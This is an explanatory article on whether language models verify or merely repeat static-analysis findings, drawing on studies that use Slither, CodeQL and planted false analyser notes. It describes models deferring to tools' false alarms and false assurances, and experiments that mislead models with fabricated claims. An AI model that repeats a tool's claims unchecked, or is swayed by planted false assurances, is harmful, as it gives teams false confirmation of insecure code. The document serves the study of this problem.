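# Do language models check static-analysis reports or repeat them?

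## What does a static-analysis report tell a model, and what would an independent audit add?

Static analysis is the automated inspection of a program without running it. A static analyser compares the code with a fixed set of rules and lists the places where a rule matches. Development teams use these lists to find security flaws before software ships. Increasingly, they also give the list and the code to a large language model, a system that has learned from text and code and can discuss both, and ask it to audit the program. If the model tests the analyser's findings, the team gets a second examination, but if it only restates them, the findings can appear confirmed when nothing has checked them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how often each of these happens.

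### Fixed rules and two kinds of error

A static-analysis rule describes a code pattern that often indicates a problem. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* that typical tools match code against known error signatures and trace the order in which statements can run and how data moves. Taint analysis is the best-known form of data tracing. Its rules specify sources, where an outsider's input enters the program, and sinks, where that input could do harm, such as a database command. The tool raises an alarm when it finds a route from a source to a sink. This step involves no judgement, so the same release with the same rules and settings should give the same findings on the same code every time.

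Four static-analysis tools are relevant here. Slither examines smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Semgrep searches source files for structural patterns without needing to build the program first. Bandit scans Python code. GitHub's CodeQL turns a program into a database and queries it.

All static analysers make mistakes, and better engineering cannot remove every mistake. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it will misbehave, so analysers approximate. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), a system that uses language models to filter out false alarms, the tools often treat every path through the code as possible, and so flag any flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive sink. Companies also run these tools over millions of lines of code, and *Sifting the Noise* (2026) notes that the tools often track paths and calling context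 less precisely to stay fast enough.

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) traced the causes of the resulting false alarms. They ran CodeQL on 167 Java project versions with known vulnerabilities, picked the ten queries that produced the most false alarms, and read 50 false findings from each. In 36.6% of the 500, the code already contained a check or constraint that the query had missed. One alarm in the Apache Jena project concerned a name from a web request that reaches a command for deleting a directory. The name does reach the command, but the code first looks it up in a register of known datasets and then resolves it under a fixed directory, so an attacker cannot choose what to delete. Another 29.4% of the false findings were in code that attackers cannot reach, such as tests and offline tools, and 27.6% came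 from queries that overlooked who controls a value or who can see an output. Because each query contributed 50 cases, these shares describe the sample and not CodeQL's alarms in general. In many of these cases, a reader who looks through the project can find the evidence against the alarm.

Tools also miss defects. A tool finds only what somebody has written a rule for, and some flaws are hard to express as rules. *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, lists authentication and access control among the problems that are hard to search for automatically. In the study of Java projects, CodeQL found only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities to which the ten queries applied. A report may also be empty because the tool never properly read the code. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) found parser errors or timeouts in 79% of their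 Semgrep cases, although every run had ended with a success status.

The model receives fairly little information from a static-analysis report. Many tools write their findings in a standard format called SARIF. Gnieciak and Szandala's minimal example contains a rule name, a severity level, two short sentences of explanation, and the file, line and columns. Reports of this kind consist of alarms, which are claims that something is wrong or that a check is missing. Some alarms also include the route from source to sink. Other analysers also issue assurances, which are claims that a check exists or that an operation is safe. Liu and Gao (2026) built such an analyser for their experiments on C and C++ code in *Trusting the Tool*. For each risky operation, it lists the conditions that hold on every path to that operation and anything the function fails to guarantee.

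### A payout function and its report

The function below, an invented example, pays out an account's whole balance. On a blockchain, the recipient may be a program that runs its own code when it receives money.

```
1  function pay_out(account, recipient):
2      amount = balance[account]
3      if amount <= 0: stop
4      sent = transfer(recipient, amount)
5      balance[account] = 0
```

Suppose an analyser returns three findings:

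- Alarm, line 4: the money leaves before the balance is set to zero.
- Alarm, line 4: the amount may be zero or negative.
- Assurance, line 5: the balance is cleared only if the transfer succeeded.

The alarm about the order of events is true, because a recipient program can call the function again while line 4 is still running and collect a second time before the balance changes. The alarm about the amount is false, since line 3 stops the function in the case it describes. The assurance is also false. Line 4 stores the outcome of the transfer in `sent`, but no later line reads it, so a customer whose transfer fails still loses the balance. The report omits the worst defect, which is that no line checks that the caller owns the account, so anyone can send anyone else's money to themselves.

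| Question | Report | A model that repeats the report | An independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a recipient collect twice? | True alarm | Defect | Defect |
| Can the amount be zero or negative? | False alarm | Defect | No defect, line 3 prevents it |
| Does a failed transfer leave the balance intact? | False assurance | No defect | Defect, nothing reads `sent` |
| Can a stranger empty the account? | No entry | No answer | Defect, no ownership check |

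A model that repeats the report and one that audits the code give the same answer on the true alarm, so agreement with the tool there doesn't show whether the model read the code. Their answers differ only where the report is wrong or misses something. A model may also do some of both. It might reject the false alarm, accept the false assurance and never check ownership, and its answer would still look like a critical reading because it disagreed with the tool once.

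### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers score tools and models with the same four counts. A true positive (TP) is a defect that the auditor flags and a false negative (FN) is a defect that it does not flag. A false positive (FP) is harmless code that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is harmless code that it leaves alone. Three measures follow:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
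- balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

If we treat the four questions in the table as separate cases, three contain defects and one is harmless. The model that repeats the report finds one of the three defects and flags the harmless case, so its recall is 1/3, its false-positive rate is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 1/6. The independent auditor has a recall of 1, a false-positive rate of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 1. Four cases are far too few for a real evaluation.

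Balanced accuracy is useful because recall alone is easy to inflate. An auditor that flags everything has perfect recall and one that flags nothing has no false positives, but both have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Tang and colleagues ran several releases of CodeQL on about 20,000 cases from open-source C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half already fixed. Between the 2021 and 2026 releases, recall rose from 0.071 to 0.207, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 0.075 to 0.213, so balanced accuracy works out at 0.50 for both. Semgrep had a recall of 0.465 and a false-positive rate of 0.479, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.49.

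These figures may understate the tools' accuracy. The study counted a case as flagged if any qualifying alarm fell in the files that the repair had changed. A vulnerable file and its repaired version are mostly identical, so one unrelated alarm can flag both. An alarm on a repaired file could also point to a different, real defect. The figures do show that knowing only that a file has an alarm gives almost no information about whether the known vulnerability is still there, so a model that based its verdict on that alone would do little better than guessing.

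Studies of static analysis often use "false-positive rate" to mean instead the share of a tool's alarms that are false. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) gives an average of 80.3% for analysers of the Rust programming language. That figure is probably of this kind, and it should not be compared with the 0.213 for CodeQL.

An independent audit by a model could find defects that a static-analysis report misses. In 2025 Gnieciak and Szandala compared three static analysers with three language models on ten small C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of alarms that are correct. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.80 and the analysers between 0.26 and 0.55, mostly because the models found more of the defects. But the models were less exact about where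 the defects were, and one model had the highest proportion of false alarms of all six tools.

Liu and Gao set a harder test, using vulnerable functions from real projects and the repaired versions of the same functions. Without any report, DeepSeek's flash model found 45% of the vulnerable versions. With its reasoning mode on, it found 78% but cleared only 36% of the repaired ones. Balanced accuracy was about 0.59 without reasoning and 0.57 with it, so reasoning made the model flag more functions without making it better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. An independent audit is useful only to the extent that the model can judge the code itself, and on subtle defects this model was not far above chance.

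### Four routes from the tool to the model

A report can reach a model in several ways, and the task changes with the route.

A static-analysis report can serve as context for an audit, in which the model sees both the code and the findings and must give its own verdict on the code. In Liu and Gao's experiments, the model sees a numbered function, the analyser's notes and a short explanation of how to read them, and must end its answer with "vulnerable" or "safe". The model can examine the whole function, including anything the notes leave out.

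In triage, by contrast, the model's task is to sort the alarms into real defects and false alarms, as in *ZeroFalse*. *Sifting the Noise* compares agents on the same task. Agents are models that can take steps of their own, such as opening more files, before they answer. An agent that triaged the payout report perfectly would uphold one alarm and dismiss the other. It would have no reason to mention the missing ownership check, because no alarm refers to it.

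A report can also arrive as feedback while a model is writing code. The model produces a draft, the analyser scans it, and the model revises it in response to the alarms. Here, a model repeats the report by editing the code to satisfy it. Given the false alarm about the payout amount, a compliant model would add a second check for negative amounts below the existing one. The extra check only makes the code untidy, but when the task requires behaviour that a rule forbids, complying with the rule breaks the program.

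Finally, an agent may call the analyser itself, as one of several tools. It receives the findings partway through its work, along with file contents and test results, and decides what to do next partly based on them. A wrong finding can therefore affect several later steps, whether or not it appears in the final answer.

### Automation bias in people

Psychologists found the same problem in cockpits and hospitals long before language models existed, and they call it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated hiring advice, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The two characteristic errors of automation bias are commission, which is following wrong advice, and omission, which is overlooking a problem because the aid did not flag it.

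Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors against a baseline with no aid. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in nine simulated cases, each of which included one drug that the patient must not receive. Without an aid, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, the students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without an aid. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the system included a drug reference. The missing alert and the false alert always occurred together, so some students may have missed the dangerous drug because the false alert distracted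 them, rather than because they relied on the system to flag it.

Studies of radiologists separate the two errors better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In another study, of cancers that an AI system had failed to mark, ten readers had a median sensitivity of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the system. Both studies used far more errors than a clinic would see, and Sánchez treats them as signals of an effect, not as estimates of its size.

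Extra effort also discourages checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The content of the advice may matter too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the bias toward accepting a machine's advice is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent for code is a false assurance that the code has no problems.

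A language model that reads an analyser's report is, like the student and the radiologist, "in the position of the human user", as Liu and Gao put it. In the payout example, repeating the alarm about negative amounts would be an error of commission. Failing to notice the missing ownership check would be an error of omission if the model would have noticed it without the report. Accepting the assurance about line 5 is also an error of commission, although it leaves a defect undetected, as an omission does. The similarity in position does not show that the errors have the same causes. Clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift, conditions that do not apply to a model reading a five-line function.

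## Does a model agree more with the tool once it has seen the report?

Developers of auditing systems sometimes give the model a static analyser's findings as a safeguard. SmartAuditFlow, the system presented in *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025), passes Slither's output to the model in the first stage of an audit. The output is meant to improve the model's judgement and provide a cross-check, because models sometimes report defects that do not exist. It can serve these purposes only if the model does more than restate Slither's findings.

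Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) asked 15 language models to audit the same smart-contract code with and without Slither's report, and counted how many of each model's findings matched Slither's. For one model, the number of matches rose by 354% when it had the report. The models also became slightly more accurate, so the rise in agreement does not by itself show that they stopped analysing the code themselves.

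### Five experiments on paired code

The code came from a test suite that two of the three researchers had published earlier, and is written in Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. For each type of defect, the suite has examples with the defect and near-identical examples without it. The study used 88 vulnerable and 88 safe examples, covering 49 types of defect. These range from serious defects, such as reentrancy, which lets a recipient collect twice in the payout function, to minor ones, such as an outdated compiler version.

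In the original suite, the name of a file or function often reveals the defect. The researchers kept these names for the first experiment and changed them for the other four, which test each of two prompts with and without Slither's report.

Three of the 15 models ran both through an online service and in compressed form on a local machine, so there were 18 configurations. The table combines the verdicts of all 18, and its counts of defects found and safe examples flagged are each out of 1,584.

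| Experiment | Names in the code | Prompt | Slither's report | Defects found | Safe examples flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Plain | No | 826 | 457 | 0.616 |
| 2 | Changed | Plain | No | 488 | 365 | 0.539 |
| 3 | Changed | Step-by-step | No | 359 | 261 | 0.531 |
| 4 | Changed | Plain | Yes | 598 | 375 | 0.570 |
| 5 | Changed | Step-by-step | Yes | 465 | 227 | 0.575 |

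Changing the names lowered balanced accuracy by 0.078, to not far above chance. Much of the models' apparent skill in the first experiment therefore came from the names. This matters for the later experiments because a model that can barely judge the code has little judgement of its own for a report to override.

### What the prompts asked for

The plain prompt told the model to act as a senior security auditor and analyze the contract thoroughly. The version with the report also told it to use Slither's output to "ground" its analysis, but to do a full manual review and not limit its findings to that output.

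In the step-by-step prompt without the report, the model first had to identify the rules that the contract must never break, such as that total deposits must cover all individual balances. It then had to look for sequences of transactions that could break them, giving priority to the logical flaws that static analysers often miss. It had to return only risks that an attacker could realistically exploit.

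The method changed when the model was given the report. The model started from Slither's findings and had to decide whether each was a real problem in this contract. Next it had to disregard the findings "for a moment" and work out the contract's rules independently, then search for flaws that Slither cannot detect. Finally, it had to try to disprove Slither's results. For example, it had to try to show that code flagged for reentrancy was harmless, and to break a withdrawal function that Slither had not flagged.

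Both prompts called for more than repetition, and the second described something close to an independent audit. But the word "ground" can also be read as an instruction to rely on the report, so some of the extra agreement under the plain prompt may come from the model following the prompt.

### More matches and slightly better verdicts

Matches with Slither rose under both prompts. With the plain prompt, they rose by 354% for Qwen3 30b thinking, a model from Alibaba. With the step-by-step prompt, they rose by 276% for DeepSeek R1 14b, which ran on the local machine. Susan and colleagues single out these two figures as clear examples, and neither is an average.

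Balanced accuracy rose by 0.032 with the plain prompt, meaning the average configuration judged about six more of the 176 examples correctly. It rose by 0.044 with the step-by-step prompt, or about eight more examples. Under each prompt, 16 of the 18 configurations improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The 18 results are not independent, because every configuration saw the same examples and some were two versions of the same model.

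The report led the models to find 110 more defects with the plain prompt and 106 more with the step-by-step prompt. It also led them to flag 10 more safe examples with the plain prompt, but 34 fewer with the step-by-step prompt.

The two models with the striking rises in agreement also gained more accuracy than most:

| Model and prompt | Rise in matches | Defects found, of 88 | Safe examples flagged, of 88 | Balanced accuracy |
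|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30b thinking, plain | 354% | 17 → 30 | 9 → 10 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 14b, step-by-step | 276% | 15 → 26 | 13 → 10 | 0.51 → 0.59 |

DeepSeek R1 14b's improvement tied for the largest of any configuration under the step-by-step prompt. If these models were copying Slither, the copying helped them on the defects the study scored.

### The "stochastic mirror"

Susan and colleagues interpret the results less favourably. They argue that with the plain prompt, the model acts less as an auditor than as a parser, a program that reads structured text and passes on its contents. They expected the step-by-step prompt to make the models more sceptical, but conclude that it often amplified the bias. They say many models used the extra reasoning to produce plausible justifications for Slither's findings instead of looking for the wrong ones. They call this a "stochastic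 mirror" effect and worry about AI agents that call security tools by themselves, because an agent that cannot critically assess its tools' findings adds no second check on them.

The total number of findings gives this reading some support. With the plain prompt, the report increased the models' findings across all configurations from about 10,900 to almost 12,900. With the step-by-step prompt, it reduced them by about a thousand, or roughly a seventh, even though matches with Slither went up, so the models must have dropped many findings that were not in Slither's report. The report may have narrowed their attention to the kinds of problems Slither detects. They may also have become better at discarding weak findings, which would fit the drop in flagged safe examples.

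Another problem with the step-by-step comparison is that the instructions changed along with the report. The version with the report also told the model to decide whether findings were real and to try to disprove them, which could make it more selective even about its own findings. A cleaner test would use the same instructions with and without the report. The plain prompts come closer to this, since they differ only in the report and the sentence explaining how to use it.

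### What a match can and cannot establish

The main weakness of the match count is that it includes every finding the model shares with Slither, correct or not. The extra matches could be false alarms that the model repeated, or real defects that it identified once Slither had reported them.

How much a model should agree with a tool depends on how good the tool is on the code in question. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to insert known defects into contracts, then ran three analysers on the results. Slither found 57.9% of the defects and raised no false alarms. On that set, a model that repeated everything Slither reported would also raise no false alarms, but it would miss more than 40% of the defects. On code where Slither raises many false alarms, repeating its reports would be far more harmful, even though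 the number of matches between model and tool could be the same.

*SmartEval* (2026), a benchmark for contracts that language models write from plain-language specifications, reports a similar statistic, comparing a model auditor with a separate run of Slither. When the auditor flagged one of four categories of defect, Slither found a problem in the same category 79.4% of the time. *SmartEval* takes this agreement as confirmation that the auditor was detecting real problems, whereas Susan and colleagues treat high agreement as a warning sign.

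Part of the difference is justified. In *SmartEval*, the model and Slither audited the contracts separately, so their agreement carries some information that it would lose if the model had read the report. But 79.4% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Slither reported an average of 6.4 issues per contract before the contracts were revised, and the categories were broad, so the tool and the model could often report the same category by chance or while pointing to different lines. They could also agree because both made the same mistake.

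A match also doesn't show that the model skipped the check. Several defect types in Susan and colleagues' suite are easy to confirm. An outdated compiler version, for example, is visible in a single line. A model working alone may notice the old version but leave it out as unimportant, then include it when Slither's report lists it. The number of matches rises even though the model's view of the code has not changed.

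### How large is 354%?

A percentage rise can look large when the starting number is small. Qwen3 30b thinking's matches rose by 354%, to about 4.5 times as many. It listed 397 findings in total with the report, so it can have had at most 87 matches without it.

The percentage increase alone is consistent with a wide range of match counts below that limit. A rise from 13 matches to 59 is 354%, and so is a rise from 87 to 395. In the first case, Slither's findings would make up about 15% of the model's list, and it would be odd to call the model a parser of the tool's output. In the second, they would make up almost the whole list. The share of a model's findings that match the tool's is more informative here than the percentage increase.

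By the same reasoning, DeepSeek R1 14b had at most about 83 matches without the report, because it listed 312 findings with it. Without the report, the models also listed about a third fewer findings under the step-by-step prompt than under the plain one, so the same number of added matches could produce a larger percentage increase. The 354% and 276% figures are therefore weak evidence about which prompt caused more copying, particularly since they come from different models.

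### Does better accuracy rule out copying?

The rise in accuracy is limited evidence in the models' favour. The study scored only the defect that each example was built to contain or lack, and left out any other problem the model reported. In the plain-prompt experiment with the report, the models listed almost 12,900 findings, but only 973 of their 3,168 verdicts counted as flags. Some of the remaining findings may have repeated the scored defect in other words, but most were probably about something else.

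The match count has no such restriction, so if a model copied several false alarms about other parts of the contract, its matches would rise while its accuracy stayed the same. The extra matches and the extra correct verdicts may be largely different findings. Neither the accuracy figures nor the match count can therefore show whether the additional agreement was justified.

Another problem is how the study recognised findings. Models describe defects in their own words, so Susan and colleagues used an automatic classifier that compares each description with a list of defect types. They checked it against about 4,000 findings they had labelled by hand. Its accuracy reached 92% after they removed three defect types from the study and added synonyms for others. They seem to have made these changes using the same labelled findings, so the classifier may be somewhat less accurate on new ones.

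According to the researchers, the classifier's main error is missing correct findings that the model has phrased unusually. They argue that the report therefore probably improves accuracy by more than they measured. That follows only if the classifier misses as many findings with the report as without it. A model that has read the report may use Slither's standard names for defects, which would help the classifier recognise its findings. Measured accuracy could then rise without the model noticing anything new. If the study identified matches in a similar way, the number of matches would rise for the same reason.

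Unreadable answers may also have affected the results for some configurations. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT Oss 120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returned output in the wrong format 136 times without the report and 31 times with the report. The study's counts for this model still add up to 176 examples, so an unreadable answer appears to have counted as finding nothing. Part of the model's apparent improvement may therefore be better formatting. This does not explain the two largest rises that the researchers highlight, because those models returned very few unreadable answers.

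These problems don't make the stochastic mirror implausible. A model defers to a tool when its verdict moves towards a claim because the tool made it, not because the code supports it. If Slither is usually right about the scored defects, a model that copied it blindly would become more accurate. Deference does harm when the tool is wrong, but the experiments do not separate those cases from the ones where the tool is right.

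### An explanation without a measurement

Susan and colleagues suggest two causes for the extra agreement. For the plain prompt, they propose that attention favours Slither's report because it is structured and definite, while the code's meaning is harder to determine. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input when it produces each word. For the step-by-step prompt, they propose that a model asked to analyse the report may treat agreement with it as a sign that the task is complete.

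Both suggestions are reasonable, but none of the five experiments measured attention or tested the second idea. The results would look much the same if the models had learned to trust security tools because the tools are often right, and other explanations are possible. A match count also cannot show that a model used its reasoning to justify a conclusion it had already accepted. To show that, the researchers would need to read the reasoning about alarms they knew to be false and check whether the model invented support for them.

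### The missing comparison

The study's most practical conclusion is that giving a model Slither's report brings little benefit over running the two separately. The researchers therefore recommend giving models a more basic representation of the program instead of the tool's findings. But the five experiments compare the model with the report only to the model without it, and never to a combined list of what Slither and the model found on their own.

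With the plain prompt, the average configuration found about 27 of the 88 defects and flagged about 20 of the 88 safe examples. With the report, it found about 33 defects and flagged about 21 safe examples. If Slither alone had found six defects that the model had missed and flagged one safe example that the model had not flagged, merging the two lists would produce the same result as giving the model the report, and the model's reading of the report would have added nothing.

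Suppose Slither flagged ten additional safe examples. Then the model must have rejected most of the false alarms, and its judgement would be valuable. If Slither had instead found 15 additional defects, the model would have rejected correct findings, and merging the lists would have worked better. The measured gain of 0.032 is compatible with all three situations. Running Slither on the same 176 examples and scoring it the same way would help distinguish them.

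### Would stronger models behave differently?

Susan and colleagues wanted models that a team could afford to use routinely, so they excluded any priced above $5 per million tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for. This ruled out the flagship models of several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The results therefore come from cheaper models, some of them compressed to run on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory.

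The restriction could matter a great deal, because most of these models were close to guessing when they worked alone. A model that cannot tell whether the code is safe has little basis for rejecting an alarm, and may do best by following a fairly reliable tool. Other models have done much better without help, at least on a narrower task. In *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfectly accurate on one collection of contracts and outperformed Slither, the best of the static analysers there. That test covered only reentrancy, one of the 49 defect types in Susan and colleagues' suite. A model that capable would be better able to detect Slither's errors about reentrancy, but it might still follow the tool.

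The small gain in accuracy may hold more generally than the rise in matches. Liu and Gao found that true notes from an analyser changed accuracy on C and C++ code by only 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). Both of Susan and colleagues' gains lie within that range, even though they used a different language, tool and scoring method. Liu and Gao also gave the models false notes about the same operations, so we can check whether a model's verdict depends on whether the notes are true.

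## How can verification be told apart from repetition?

Suppose 50 of 100 functions are vulnerable. A static analyser flags 30 of the vulnerable functions and 20 of the safe ones. If we count unflagged functions as predicted safe, the tool classifies 60 of the 100 correctly.

A language model then audits the same functions without the report. Of the functions the tool flagged, the model flags 18 of the 30 vulnerable ones and 6 of the 20 safe ones. Of the functions the tool did not flag, the model flags 12 of the 20 vulnerable ones and 9 of the 30 safe ones. The model agrees with the tool on 53 functions and classifies 65 correctly.

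The team then gives the model the report. The table compares three possible responses. A verifier checks each alarm against the code and accepts all the true alarms and four false ones. An accepting model accepts every alarm but audits the rest of the code as before. A repeater copies the tool's verdict on every function.

| | Model alone | Verifier | Accepting model | Repeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
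| True alarms accepted, of 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms accepted, of 20 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged vulnerable functions found, of 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Unflagged safe functions flagged, of 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Agreement with the tool | 53% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 79% | 63% | 60% |

Agreement rises in all three cases, so the rise Susan and colleagues measured would fit any of them. Accuracy separates the verifier from the other two here only because the tool raises so many false alarms. If the tool had flagged 10 safe functions instead of 20, and the model alone still flagged 30% of all safe functions, accepting every alarm would raise accuracy from 65% to 70%, and so would copying the whole report.

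The verifier accepts 20% of the tool's false alarms, while the accepting model and the repeater both accept 100%. Those two can be told apart by their recall on code that the tool did not flag, which is 60% for the accepting model and 0% for the repeater.

Both figures should be compared with the model's results without the tool. The model flagged 6 of the 20 safe functions before it saw any alarm, so some of the false alarms it later accepts may be mistakes it would have made anyway. A low acceptance rate can also come from distrust, since a model that rejected every alarm would accept no false ones, but no true ones either. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false alarms is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Without the tool, the model flags 60% of the functions with true alarms and 30% of those with false ones. For the verifier the rates are 100% and 20%,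 and for the accepting model both are 100%.

### Agreement before and after the report

In the example, the model working alone makes its errors independently of the tool. It flags 60% of the vulnerable functions and 30% of the safe ones, whether or not the tool flagged them. Their agreement is therefore useful, because it raises the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable from 60% (30 of the 50 that the tool flags) to 75% (18 of the 24 that both flag).

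Once the accepting model has read the report, it agrees with all 50 alarms. Its confirmation adds no information, because 60% of those functions are vulnerable, the same as before. The verifier confirms 34 alarms, and 30 of them (88%) are true. So a confirmation from a model that has read the report can be more informative than an independent one or not informative at all, and readers can't tell which from the number of confirmations.

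The 79.4% agreement with Slither in *SmartEval* appears to be independent, because neither the auditor's published instructions nor the description of its inputs mentions Slither's output. But the rate covers only the categories of defect that the model flagged, so it isn't affected by anything that Slither found and the model missed. *SmartEval* also doesn't estimate how much agreement would occur by chance.

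*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, using 44 findings from the static analyser Snyk Code as the answer key. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. The models could read the project files but not the findings. The best configuration had an F1 score of 75.4%. Snyk Code scored 100% because the answer key was its own output, and a model that had copied the findings would have scored 100% too. The researchers say that treating the findings as the truth would be circular, and they present the scores as measures of agreement.

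The score penalises the models equally for two disagreements with Snyk Code, even though the models appear to be wrong in only one of them. Both concern SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. In one project, the code builds a query from the user's input and passes it to a helper function that only prints the query and returns an empty list. All 25 model runs reported an injection, but Snyk Code correctly did not, because there is no database to attack. In another project, the code inserts an identifier directly into a command that deletes database entries. All 25 runs reported this too, and the researchers think it is probably a real flaw that Snyk Code missed.

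Running the models again would not have helped to tell verification from repetition. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched Snyk Code's, 134 appeared in all five runs of the same configuration, compared with 22 of the 161 that did not match. The false SQL injection also appeared in every run, so consistency does not show that a finding is correct.

### Planting false claims

Another problem with splitting a tool's natural alarms into true and false ones is that they concern different functions. A model might reject a false alarm when the check that disproves it is on the line above, but accept one that takes more work to disprove. Someone also has to establish which alarms are false. Liu and Gao avoided both problems by keeping the function the same and changing only the analyser's notes.

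The researchers took pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from a dataset called PrimeVul. The repair, which the model never sees, shows which operations matter. For the vulnerable version, they replaced the analyser's true warnings about those operations with invented assurances. According to one assurance, line 12 checks an index before the program uses it, but line 12 contains only a return statement.

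For the repaired version, they restored the warnings that the repair had resolved and deleted the notes about the check that disproves them. If there was no such warning, they falsely claimed that a real check did not protect the operation. A model could disprove every false claim by reading the function.

The baseline for each false note is a set of true notes about the same operations in the same function. Any note directs the model to particular lines, so a comparison with no notes would mix that effect with the effect of the note being false. For example, DeepSeek's flash model without reasoning was 0.06 more accurate with true notes about the relevant operations than with no notes, although the confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.12) includes zero.

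The match is not perfect for vulnerable functions, however, because the true notes contain a correct warning, and the false version removes that warning as well as adding an assurance. If the model then misses the defect, it may have believed the assurance or only lacked the help of the warning. In one variant, Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, including the false ones, and accuracy on these functions did not change. That suggests the lost warning explains at least part of the drop in accuracy. It doesn't settle the question, because a model may also take the lack of a warning on a listed operation as a sign that the operation is safe.

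### Measuring movement towards a claim

Liu and Gao measure deference by how far a false note moves the model's verdicts towards what the note claims, compared with the matched true notes. P stands for the share of functions that receive a given verdict:

- assurance shift = P(safe, with false assurances) − P(safe, with true notes), on vulnerable functions
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable, with false alarms) − P(vulnerable, with true notes), on repaired functions
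- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Each shift ranges from −1 to 1. A shift of 1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, 0 means they had the same effect as the true notes, and a negative value means they pushed verdicts the other way. The asymmetry ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive value means the model follows false assurances more than false alarms.

For example, Liu and Gao tested DeepSeek's flash model without reasoning on 83 vulnerable functions, with both true notes and false assurances. The model flagged ten functions only with the true notes and one only with the false assurances. With the false assurances, it called eight of those ten safe and gave no verdict on the other two. The assurance shift is about (8 − 1) / 83, or 0.08.

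Of 67 repaired functions, the model cleared eight more when given the false alarms than when given the true notes, and it flagged none that it had cleared before. The alarm shift is about −8/67, or −0.12, and the asymmetry is about 0.20. These values are approximate because they assume the model gave a verdict in all the other cases.

With the false notes, the model gave nine fewer correct verdicts on the vulnerable functions and eight more on the repaired ones. Overall accuracy barely reflects these changes because they nearly cancel out: it fell by less than one percentage point over all 150 functions.

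Separate accuracy figures for vulnerable and repaired functions would show nearly the same thing as the two shifts. On a vulnerable function, "safe" is the wrong answer, so the assurance shift equals the loss of accuracy, apart from answers without a verdict. The same is true of the alarm shift on repaired functions. The measure is useful because it puts the two kinds of false claim on the same scale.

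The asymmetry should be reported with the separate assurance and alarm shifts, though, because models that respond differently to false notes can have the same asymmetry. If false notes of either kind made a model 0.10 more likely to answer "safe", its assurance shift would be 0.10, its alarm shift −0.10 and its asymmetry 0.20. A model that followed 20% of the false assurances and was unaffected by false alarms would also have an asymmetry of 0.20, but its shifts would be 0.20 and 0.

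### Models with a strong leaning

A model's leaning, its general tendency to call code vulnerable or safe, can hide deference if it is strong. For example, a model might give every function a suspicion score from 0 to 10, flag those that score 5 or more, and lower the score by 2 for each assurance it accepts. One assurance would change the verdict on a function that scored 6, which drops to 4, but not on one that scored 9, which drops to 7. If the model scores most functions at 9, it can accept every false assurance and still find nearly all the vulnerable functions. False alarms would also change few verdicts, because the model already flags almost everything.

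Alibaba's qwen-plus came close to this. With true notes, it flagged 77% of the functions and cleared only 31% of the repaired ones. False assurances seemed to have little effect on it at first, as it found 88% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 87% with false assurances. But in a later test on new functions, false assurances reduced the share it found from 89% to 78%. Its tendency to flag functions can't fully explain why the tests differed, because it found almost the same share with true notes in both. Some of the difference is probably chance, since the first sample contained only 83 vulnerable functions with false assurances.

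Liu and Gao acknowledge that the direction-aware measure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Neither kind of false note changed the verdicts of Moonshot's kimi-k2.6, which flagged 79% of the functions with true notes. The model may have ignored the false notes, or they may have influenced it too little to change its verdict.

Liu and Gao tried and rejected an analysis that counted only the verdicts that could have changed. For false alarms, such an analysis takes the functions that the model had cleared and measures what share it flags when given a new note. They rejected it because changes to the prompt that left its content the same flipped a similar share of verdicts. A model clears some functions by chance, and selecting the functions it cleared once includes these cases. Because of regression to the mean, the model will flag many of them on another attempt, whatever the new note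 claims.
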